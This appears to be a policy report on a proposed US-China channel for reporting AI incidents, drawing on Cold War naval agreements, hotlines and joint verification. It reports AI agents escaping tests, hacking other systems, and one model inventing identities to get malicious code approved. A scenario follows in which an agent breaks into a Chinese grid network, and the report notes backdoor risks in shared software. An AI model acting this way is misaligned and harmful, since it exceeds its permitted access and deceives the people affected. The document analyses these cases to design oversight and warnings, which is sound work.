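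China has also suspended contacts to show displeasure. In August 2022 it cancelled military talks, including those on safety at sea, over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two sides resumed contact after the Woodside summit, but in November 2024, within days of the Lima statement, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called this the first breakdown in a year. The American and Soviet navies continued their reviews through the crises of the early 1980s. This may be partly because the 1972 agreement required six months' notice to leave, whereas Beijing can cancel a meeting in a day.

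### Why China may distrust crisis lines

China has a reason for reluctance that the Soviet Union did not have. American and Soviet ships harassed each other all over the world, so both navies gained from safer encounters. Most American encounters with Chinese forces happen near China, because the United States sends ships and aircraft there and China rarely sends its own close to California. From Beijing's point of view, the safest course would be for the Americans to stay away, and agreeing to rules for safe encounters would imply that their presence is normal.

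Making encounters safer may also encourage more of them. Suppose the United States conducts 20 close patrols a year, each with a 1% chance of a collision, or one collision every five years on average. If a crisis line and better rules halve the risk per patrol and the United States responds by doubling its patrols, the expected number of collisions stays the same. China then faces twice as many patrols and is no safer. These numbers are invented, and Washington might not add any patrols. But Chinese planners could reasonably prefer to leave the Americans unsure whether anyone would answer the telephone, hoping the uncertainty will make them careful.

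This dispute comes up even when talks go well. Particle.news' *U.S., China Wrap Hawaii Maritime Talks, Set 2026 MMCA Follow-Up* reports that at the November 2025 maritime meeting, both sides called the exchanges frank and constructive, but China criticised American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea.

The argument against the Chinese position is that uncertainty deters only deliberate acts, not accidents such as a pilot misjudging a turn. After a collision, both governments need to find out quickly whether it was intentional. China's view also becomes harder to defend as its navy sails further from home and its captains meet foreign warships more often.

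### The 2026 pledge

Military contacts between the United States and China improved under Trump's second administration, at least according to official statements. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up direct military channels, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. In July 2026 a Pentagon official told guests at the Chinese embassy that the department was repairing a "once broken" channel, Robson (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes. China's ambassador welcomed the improvement at the same event, but listed Taiwan first among four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge.

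After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, both governments promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on the subject "as soon as possible". According to ABC News, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

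American and Chinese officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3. They agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese defence ministry, in an account published by Xinhua, spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation. Neither account included an announcement of a memorandum. A Pentagon office director and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations, and they would have needed approval from much more senior officials to agree to anything new.

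China may not be the main cause of the delay this time. According to the Russian magazine Profile, the South China Morning Post reported in mid-November that divisions inside the American administration were slowing the talks and that negotiators hoped for a result before the Shenzhen summit. The day after the summit, Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reviewed the recent military contacts, including the November meeting in Washington, without mentioning a signature.

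Global Times did report steady work at a lower level. The maritime talks met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, where officers reviewed how each side had followed the 2014 rules and chose topics for 2027. These talks are the closest the United States and China have come to the yearly naval reviews of the Cold War. They will be better evidence of a lasting change if they continue through the next dispute over Taiwan.

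### How well the comparison fits AI

Two features of the Cold War agreements apply to AI with little change. A line for reporting AI incidents would not slow either side's AI development, and either side could easily stop using it. Under the earlier decision rule, the losses are small and recoverable, provided the messages reveal little sensitive information.

Limiting the subject of an AI agreement is harder. Whether two ships have collided is clear to both crews. An AI incident could be the theft of a model's parameters, a program breaking into computers without being told to, or a criminal using a chatbot to write code for an attack. Governments regard some of these as accidents, some as crimes and some as espionage, which they will not discuss.

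The difference in who is in charge may matter more. Navies own their ships, and an admiral can order a captain to stop. In AI, the first people to notice a problem are likely to be engineers at a private company, which may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or lost customers. An official who answers a call from the rival government might know less about the incident than the caller. Naval officers on both sides also shared long-established rules of seamanship, whereas AI developers and officials have no comparable rules to cite when they disagree about what went wrong.

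Routine use of a channel depends on having something safe to discuss. Discussing a near miss at sea revealed little, because both crews had watched it happen and often had photographs. When an AI model misbehaves inside a company's computers, only that company knows. An honest report could show a rival an unfixed security hole or an unexpected ability. The side with more to report would also reveal more, and it might have more to report only because it looks harder for problems.

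Attribution is the greatest difficulty, because software doesn't carry a flag and a number as a warship does. If software shut down an American port, and investigators traced it to an open-weight Chinese model running on hijacked computers in a third country, the Chinese government might truthfully deny involvement. But it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. Soviet sailors could watch Johnson's aircraft in 1967, but American officials would have no quick way to check Beijing's denial. A message could still help, for example by passing on technical details that investigators can test, but a denial alone would be much less convincing.

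For these reasons, the hotline is a better model for most AI incidents than the naval agreement. Leaders can use a hotline before anyone has agreed on the facts, whereas the naval rules worked because each side could repeatedly see whether the other obeyed them. The naval rules do suit one kind of AI, the systems that steer military hardware. A drone boat closing on a destroyer is visible and belongs to a state, and it can frighten a crew just as a human captain can. The officers who already review the 2014 rules every year could extend them to uncrewed ships and aircraft, specifying what distances to keep and what signals to give, without asking how the software works.

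## A channel for warning a rival about AI incidents

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create an AI incident channel and hold a dialogue on AI. They published very little about how the channel would work.

### What the two governments agreed

The White House published its account late on Friday, September 25, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages. Each is three sentences long, and they are almost identical.

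| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Status of the talks** | Established | Agreed on |
| **Subject of the talks** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **What the channel covers** | SI incidents | AI incidents |

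The match suggests that officials settled the wording together, which they evidently did not do after Shenzhen. The main difference is again the name of the technology, although the White House wrote that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", as Stan reported. The difference is probably harmless, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting a runaway drone could argue that its software was not super intelligence.

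Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because the first had already taken place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the two sides held it during their eighth round of trade talks, a few days before the summit. At those talks, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

### What remained unsettled

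Neither text defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or requires anyone to answer. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted the missing definition at once. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover staffing, the threshold for reporting an incident or what should happen after a report.

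Bessent added a few details in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected a direct line for serious incidents and an exchange of testing methods. According to EconoTimes, each government would promptly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This is narrower than the September wording because, read strictly, it does not cover a government that finds a foreign model in its networks and wants to ask about it.

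Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese business site, described the channel in late September as still a concept. Bessent was leading for the United States, but no Chinese body had clearly taken charge. The commentary also said that the two sides disagreed over who decides that a threat is serious, and that China was unwilling to let one side set the definition.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Huxiu expected it in Shenzhen, but as of November 17, the day before the summit there began, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen but did not go into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Five days after they met, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's article for Caixin still described the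 dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the session or counted the leaders' conversation as the dialogue.

Trade officials are an odd choice to run an emergency channel because they don't keep engineers on duty at night, though they know each other and meet often, which helped them reach an agreement quickly. A tariff dispute could also interrupt the talks, but there is some evidence that they can continue during a dispute. Huxiu reports that American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation on September 8, and China still attended. The American trade representative had kept chip export controls off the agenda.

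### From a company's alarm to a rival's reply

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations from the think tank IAPS, calls for a light but formal mechanism. Even a light mechanism has to pass a message through several people.

A warning starts at a company, where someone has to notice that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, has gone beyond its task. An agent may take thousands of actions in a night, and no engineer reads them all. Companies can set other software to watch for connections that the agent has no reason to make. If that fails, the victim finds out first, and the warning has to go in the opposite direction, from the victim's side to the company's.

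The company then has to tell its own government, but its lawyers will want to establish the facts before anyone writes a document that a court might read. Many disclosure laws also allow several days, which suits a regulator but is far too slow for a foreign government trying to decide whether it is under attack. A better rule would require the company to send a short notice within an hour to one office that is always open, and would protect the company from penalties for honest mistakes in it.

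Next, officials decide whether to notify the rival. Intelligence agencies may object that a warning would reveal how much the United States can detect. The duty officer also has to find out whether the "accident" is really a secret American operation, but may not have the clearance to be told. The officer could then write in good faith that no government agency was involved when one was. One remedy is to keep a senior official with full clearance on call and send the message after 30 minutes unless that official stops it.

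The message itself should contain what the recipient needs in order to stay calm and protect itself, and very little else. EconoTimes quotes a similar idea from Kyle Chan of Brookings, who said cooperation might start with limited technical information that gives away nothing sensitive. Chan also warned that distrust could hold it back. A first message might look like this invented one:

| Field | Example |
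|---|---|
| **Number and time** | US-7, sent at 19:40 UTC |
| **Event** | An AI agent left a test and entered a network in Guangdong |
| **Control** | No US government body ordered or directed it |
| **Status** | The company has stopped the agent, but copies may remain |
| **Details to check** | Times of the connections and the addresses they came from |
| **Request** | Confirm receipt, and report any activity after 19:15 UTC |

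The example leaves out the company, the model, how the agent escaped and which flaw it used to get in. The recipient can check the times and addresses against its own records, so it does not have to take the whole message on trust.

The channel also needs authentication, because a forged warning could do great harm and AI can now imitate an official's voice. A written message with a digital signature is safer than a telephone call, but the signature is only as secure as the mathematics behind it. This concern is no longer just theoretical, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December. The companies say the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected, but China might not want to rely on American standards. The two governments could instead exchange one-time keys in person, as Washington and Moscow did for the 1963 hotline.

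The recipient should acknowledge the message in two stages. An automated system can confirm within seconds that the message has arrived, and a duty officer can confirm within perhaps 15 minutes that somebody has read it. The officer needs standing permission to send this confirmation without waiting for a political leader's approval.

During the follow-up, engineers on both sides compare records while diplomats stay in touch. Early reports of computer break-ins are often wrong, so each side should send updates at fixed times, perhaps every six hours, even if it has learned nothing new. A fixed schedule makes corrections look routine and missed updates easy to notice.

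Finally, both governments have to close the case. If neither confirms that the agent is gone, Chinese network defenders may stay on alert for weeks and blame the agent for the next fault. A short joint note could record what happened and which points remain in dispute. Yearly meetings could then review closed cases. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend standing talks modelled on the two countries' maritime meetings, because such talks have lasted when they were regular, narrow and useful to both sides.

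Lawfare points out that the governments could build a new line or add AI to an existing one. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and were meant to handle routine notices, such as those of missile tests, so that they would already have practice exchanging messages when an urgent one came. A similar office for AI would suit the task better than a line between two finance officials.

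### Which incidents should count

A channel that reported every incident would soon be useless. According to Huxiu, the British institute CLTR had recorded 1,664 cases of AI escaping human control by August 2026, including 306 in July. Forwarding even a tenth of July's cases would have meant about one message a day.

A national-security test largely leaves the sender to decide what to report. This is simple, but the recipient can't tell what silence means. Governments could instead use a more specific threshold. They could report incidents that cause serious harm, such as deaths or the loss of an essential service; any case where an AI system enters a network in the other country without permission; events that the other side might mistake for an attack; or discoveries that endanger both countries, even if nothing has happened yet.

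Incidents from 2026 provide a test of such a channel. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. According to ChinaTechNews, it emerged in August that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. Reuters reported in December that both companies had disclosed cases of agents escaping from tests and hacking other systems.

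A third case involved China directly. That spring, during the American conflict with Iran, a US military analyst used a chatbot to examine information about a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu takes the story from CNN, which cited four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

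The December cryptography announcement differs because nothing had gone wrong. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly said that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet today. They told the US government before the public, and kept the affected algorithms and their methods secret. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after an American briefing. Neither the companies nor the agency saw an immediate threat.

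| Would the US have to warn China? | Serious harm | Entry into a Chinese network | Could look like an attack | Danger to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agent in Australia** | No | No | No | No |
| **The same agent in a Chinese government site** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Anthropic's model and its false identities** | No | No, on the reported facts | Only if it had targeted people in China | No |
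| **The error about the cargo ship** | No | No | Yes, if China saw the forces gathering | No |
| **The cryptographic weaknesses** | No | No | No | Yes |

A threshold of serious harm would not have produced a single warning, though it is the easiest to defend in public. By the time an incident meets it, the other government is already angry. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, to which both countries belong, offers a better starting point. It requires a warning when radioactive material may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety on the other side, even if no one has been hurt yet.

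Entry into the other country's network is the closest equivalent for AI, and probably the best threshold to start with. There is little room to argue about whether it happened. A warning about it also reveals little, because the recipient owns the network and can find most of the evidence itself, as with a near miss at sea.

That rule would not cover the cargo ship, or one of Lawfare's scenarios, in which an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and the US military wants China to know that the behaviour is unintended. The channel should also carry warnings about events that could look like an attack, but a duty to report them would be hard to enforce because it depends on guessing what the rival fears. The agreement could permit these warnings and require only the reports of entry. Governments should also be free to send messages about models that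 belong to neither of them. In Lawfare's other scenario, China learns that a third country's AI is gathering money and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and the two powers might have only minutes to act.

The cryptographic weaknesses are the hardest case. Chinese banks and ministries use much of the same cryptography as American ones, so a warning could protect people in both countries. A surprise announcement might also make Beijing suspect that the United States was already reading its messages. But intelligence agencies value such weaknesses, and even naming an algorithm would show every laboratory with a strong model where to look. Washington could sensibly compromise by sending Beijing the public statement a few hours early, with advice to move to newer standards faster. This would reveal only what the public will soon know. Further details should wait until the affected systems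 are safe.

### An American agent in a Chinese network

Suppose a company in California is testing an agent on a copy of an electricity company's network. The agent gets onto the internet and enters the network of a real electricity company in Guangdong, whose customers include the military command responsible for the South China Sea. Nobody in the US government knows about the intrusion.

Chinese engineers see a skilled intruder that works faster than any human team and connects through computers in the United States. Nothing in the network shows whether a government sent it. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that a military cyber operation by an AI system could leave either government with minutes to decide what the other intended. Beijing can disconnect the network, which could cause a blackout, or keep watching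 and risk something worse. It might also retaliate by disrupting an American electricity company. American officials, unaware of the intrusion, would see that as an unprovoked attack.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, worries about this kind of misreading. According to EconoTimes's summary, he argues that a technical event could be mistaken for an attack because the two countries share no criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no understanding of how to respond. He cites Cold War crisis contacts as an example of what is missing.

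Now suppose that a warning arrives 40 minutes after the break-in, with times and addresses that match the Chinese records. Beijing still has to consider that the warning may be a trick. How far it should change its mind depends on how often each kind of sender would write. Imagine that the United States would send a warning after 80% of real accidents, and would send a false one to cover 20% of deliberate attacks. Bayes' rule then gives Beijing these estimates of the chance that the intrusion is deliberate:

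| Beijing's estimate before any message | No channel exists | A warning arrives | A channel exists, but no warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| **70%** | 70% | 37% | 90% |

If Beijing would retaliate at anything above 60%, a warning prevents a mistaken reprisal in the 70% case. The 50% case is more troubling, because Beijing would have waited if there were no channel, but with one it takes the missing warning as a sign of guilt and retaliates. The company may simply not have noticed that its agent was gone, so a channel makes undetected accidents more dangerous.

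The remedy is to let the victim ask questions through the channel, instead of limiting it to each government's reports about its own models. Before acting, Beijing could send the addresses it has found and allow an agreed time, perhaps two hours, for Washington to check with its companies. Beijing could protect its own network in the meantime. Two hours may be too long if the power is already failing, but most intruders spend some time inside a network before they do any damage.

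A warning is also more convincing if it would ruin a real attack. An honest sender loses almost nothing by helping Chinese engineers find and remove the agent, whereas an attacker would lose the operation. If attackers sent such messages in only 5% of cases instead of 20%, the 37% in the table would fall to 13%. The details that let the recipient check a warning therefore make it more credible, just as data center inspections burden a cheat more than an honest company.

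### What a warning could expose

The most serious loss would come from revealing an unrepaired security flaw. American officials have reason to worry about this because China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require suppliers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so a flaw that reached a Chinese company through the channel would soon reach the state. China has similar grounds to distrust American intelligence agencies. A first message can usually help the recipient block the agent without explaining the flaw, and the software's maker can then prepare a repair before anyone shares more. Chinese engineers may still work out the flaw from the traces the agent left, but they could do that without a warning too.

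False warnings have uses besides covering an attack. A government might send one to see how quickly its rival finds an intruder, to get it to shut down a working system, or to blame a foreign company's model just before trade talks. The two sides can make warnings less useful for testing detection speed by agreeing that a recipient need only confirm receipt, not reveal what it found. A shared log would help deter the other uses, because a government that sent three baseless warnings in a year would have to explain them at the annual review. But it would not stop a government that was saving a single false warning for a war.

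Reluctance to admit fault is a more ordinary obstacle. Companies fear lawsuits, and an official who forwards a report may have to explain why nobody prevented the escape. The agreement could provide that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. This provision would bind the two governments, but Congress would have to pass a law to keep the report out of private lawsuits. Confidentiality would make officials more willing to send warnings, but it would also let both governments hide embarrassing incidents from their own citizens. Publishing the number and type of messages each year would preserve some accountability without exposing any single case.

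The last danger is that nobody answers in a crisis, as happened to American callers in 2001 and 2023. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Daily test messages would show that the equipment works, and unannounced drills at night and on holidays would show how long people take to respond. The governments should agree to continue the tests during political disputes, so that stopping them would attract attention. However, drills can show only that a duty officer will acknowledge a message, not that Xi or Trump will allow a useful reply in a real crisis.

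Washington could test the channel before the two sides settle every detail. It could write up the Australian incident as a warning, mark it as an exercise and send it to whichever office Beijing names. The main facts are already public, so the message would reveal very little. If Beijing could not name an office, the United States would learn that before an emergency.

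## Joint safety research and the risk of leaking capabilities

Joint safety research can leak capabilities by unintentionally giving a rival knowledge that helps it build more powerful AI. How much leaks depends mainly on the subject the researchers choose. An incident channel, for example, needs a definition of an incident, which American and Chinese researchers could write together without either side learning how to build a better model. Other joint safety research is riskier because some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable.

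### How a safety method made models more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a safety technique with this side effect. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on safety, developed its modern form in 2017 for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a rule for it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip.

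To apply RLHF to a language model, developers ask people to compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The developers then train the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

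RLHF trains models to give answers people prefer. People like answers that are correct and to the point as well as polite and harmless, so the same training improves both usefulness and safety. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. RLHF made the small model's knowledge easier to use, even though it knew no more than the large one. That ease of use matters as much to an army that wants a planning assistant as to a company selling a chatbot.

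It is hard to say how typical RLHF is of safety research. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared the scores of many models and found that results on many popular safety tests rise closely with general capability. That is a reason for caution about the tests, but it doesn't show that safety research causes gains in capability, because a more capable model may simply do better on safety tests too.

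### Four risks in four areas of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to separate risky joint projects from safer ones, and it considers four risks.

Joint research may advance the global frontier by making the world's best AI systems more powerful. A government that wanted this gain for itself would lose by sharing it. If the new capability is dangerous enough, the research may be a mistake even for a country working alone.

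Cooperation may also help the rival more than oneself, even when both sides learn the same thing. Suppose that training a model able to shut down power grids takes 100 units of computing power, and that the United States can spare 350 units and China 50. If a joint project halves the requirement, China becomes able to train the model, which the United States could already do.

A project may expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage an AI hacker could do to a country's power grid need to know the grid's weak points, and few governments would describe those to a rival.

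Cooperation may create opportunities for deliberate harm. A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software, giving itself a secret way to get in or change how the software behaves. It could also use shared computers for a purpose the other side never approved.

Bucknall and colleagues rate each risk for four areas of research. Verification covers methods for checking claims about an AI system or the computers used to train or run it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it behaves.

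| | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

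Verification is a relatively safe topic for joint research because it usually confirms a claim that somebody has already made. A method for proving how much computing power a company used to train a model doesn't improve the model. The two sides can also agree beforehand on what an inspector may learn. The Open Skies Treaty did this for the unarmed observation flights its members made over each other's territory. It allowed only certified sensors of a set resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

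Some risk remains. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center may also notice what kind they are and how the guards protect them. A partner that helped write the checking software could leave a flaw that hides its own violations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find such flaws. This should work better for software than for chips, since few outsiders can take a chip apart.

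Protocols are safer still because they mostly record what both sides already know. A rule that governments must report any AI system that enters a foreign network without permission does not reveal how to build such a system. A common definition of an incident would also let each country compare its records with the other's. The danger is more political than technical, because governments have used international standards to favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues give Chinese examples from telecommunications, although they consider these the exception.

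Shared computers are harder to control because a cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, though sharing them gives each partner a better chance of noticing what the other is doing. The main problem with evaluations is elicitation, the techniques testers use to get the best possible performance from a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. That instruction is as useful to a developer who wants a better product as it is to a tester who wants to know the worst a model could do. Tests for biological weapons add another problem because the questions themselves can contain expert knowledge.

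These ratings are expert judgement. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure any leaks or try to compare the benefits of the four areas. Some of the low ratings assume that partners will avoid the riskier topics within an area. For example, certain mathematical methods of verification can reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about. The "minimal" rating therefore applies only to carefully chosen verification projects. Two of the 22 contributors work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists and has an interest in finding topics for those talks.

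The ranking is still convincing, because confirming a known fact about a model teaches a rival less than finding out how to get more from it. Verification also has an advantage that the ratings don't capture. It would make later restraint measures safer by detecting cheating faster, which a shared definition or a shared computer would hardly do.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. American officials worried that an ally or a rogue officer might seize one of the American weapons kept on allied bases in Europe. They had as much reason to worry about a rogue Soviet officer, whose weapon might hit an American city.

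The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined such transfers in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). As Bucknall and colleagues summarise the case, both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Soviet engineers needed only the idea to design locks for their own bombs.

Sharing safety technology without leaking capabilities is much harder when the technology is complex. Engineers can't learn a complicated device from a short description, so they have to work closely with its builders, and both sides then see far more than the device. Later American locks were also built more deeply into the weapons, so explaining them would have meant explaining how the weapons worked. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with such locks.

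Even a simple lock on a weapon has a side effect similar to RLHF's. A leader who trusts the locks may feel free to send weapons closer to the front or keep more of them ready to fire. The United States evidently thought the locks were worth this side effect, and it was probably right, since the Soviet Union was deploying weapons anyway.

For AI, a useful test of whether a safety idea can be shared without leaking capabilities is whether it can be fully explained on one page. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's parameters would pass. An American company would benefit if Chinese companies adopted this rule, because a stolen Chinese model could be used against anyone. A method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests would fail, because it works only with the right data and extensive practical experience in training. Unfortunately, much of the safety research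 that matters most for frontier models also depends on such data and experience.

### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

American and Soviet scientists went much further in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate had never ratified the treaty, but both governments said they were complying with it. For most of the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

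The accusations came from seismology. Experts averaged the strength of an explosion's waves at many stations to obtain a magnitude m, then worked out the yield q from

m = A + B log q + a correction for the local rock.

The constants A and B came from past tests, mostly in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. When the United States applied its Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965, it got 300 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American officials corrected Soviet results by only about half as much as the data suggested, so a legal test could look like a violation.

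President Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A faster wave means a larger explosion. Engineers must measure the distance between the bomb and the cable carefully, because an error of one metre changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

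Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a joint trial at their Washington summit in December 1987. Their foreign ministers signed an agreement on the details in Moscow on May 30, 1988, according to *Lab-to-Lab*, an archive on cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories. Each country would explode one bomb at its own site while teams from both measured the explosion with their own equipment. The first test took place in Nevada on August 17 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on September 14.

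The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans, who hosted the test. CORRTEX measured their explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty's limit, while the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was legal. The experiment still achieved its official purpose. The two governments signed new rules for checking compliance with the treaty in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

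CORRTEX belongs to a family of methods that are more intrusive than seismology, according to the technical study *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods*. A visiting team had to put its cable a few metres from the bomb and know how the hosts had placed the device. The White House nevertheless praised CORRTEX for its "nonintrusiveness" on the day of the second test (Reagan Library, 1988). Both delegations also included intelligence agents, according to *Interview with Troy Wade* (Leavitt, 2004), an oral history with an American who helped negotiate the experiment. Governments would surely send agents to joint AI projects too, so these projects have to be safe even if some of the scientists are spies.

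Personal contact may have mattered more than the measurements. Siegfried Hecker, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory at the time of the later exchanges, quotes the head of the Soviet team as saying that it did. Hecker's *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* describes how those contacts led to visits between the weapons laboratories in February 1992, when the US government feared that unpaid Soviet scientists might sell their skills abroad. The two countries' laboratories then worked together for nearly 25 years, including on the security of Russian weapons. Nobody had planned this collaboration in 1988. It depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union and almost stopped once relations worsened.

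Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan administration promoted CORRTEX partly to put off a complete ban on testing. The method requires a hole drilled before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be useless for enforcing a ban. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration wrote that opponents of a ban regarded these limitations "as virtues". Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted to end testing, but the official's account supports the charge.

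Seismology, the less intrusive method, might also have been good enough. American officials described seismic estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that 95% of the readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining estimates from three independent kinds of seismic wave reduces the factor to about 1.5, and calibration at the Soviet site would have reduced it further. The administration claimed a factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, but a 1988 study for Congress concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. Even with a factor of two, a government that cheated with a 300-kiloton test would have had less than one chance in 40 of the test appearing legal.

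Two lessons carry over to AI. Scientists should first try the verification method that reveals least, and look for a more intrusive one only if the first is not accurate enough. Governments should also agree in advance how accurate a method must be and what they will do if it passes. Otherwise they could spend years studying how to verify an AI pause that neither intends to begin.

### Cooperation up to late 2026

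American and Chinese scientists already collaborate on more AI research than scientists from any other pair of countries. In safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the leading source of foreign co-authors for Americans, and it stayed ahead in the data Bucknall and colleagues used. But most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data leave out 2023 and 2024, which were incomplete, so they end just as the present race was beginning.

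Scientists also meet in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from rival countries, who often report back to their governments. The best known on AI safety are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, organised by the Safe AI Forum. They bring together senior researchers from the West, such as Yoshua Bengio, and from China, such as Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants listed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they called for joint work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues later rated among the safest subjects for joint research.

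The talks carry little risk, because the participants debate general principles and publish what they agree on. They also bind nobody, since scientists who sign a statement in Venice have no authority over data centers in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. The talks are most useful for identifying subjects that officials could take up later, and they can continue when governments are not speaking.

An official project would need an institution on each side. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. It is a network, not a government agency with a large staff. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both studies safety and builds large models. An American partner could not be sure that information it shared with the laboratory's safety researchers would not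 reach its model developers, and Chinese officials could raise the same concern about any American company that does both kinds of work.

The United States, China and about 28 other countries contributed to an official scientific review, the 2024 interim report on the safety of advanced AI. Reviewing published work is among the safest kinds of cooperation, though governments may disagree over the conclusions. The AI passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes from the September 2026 agreement do not mention joint research.

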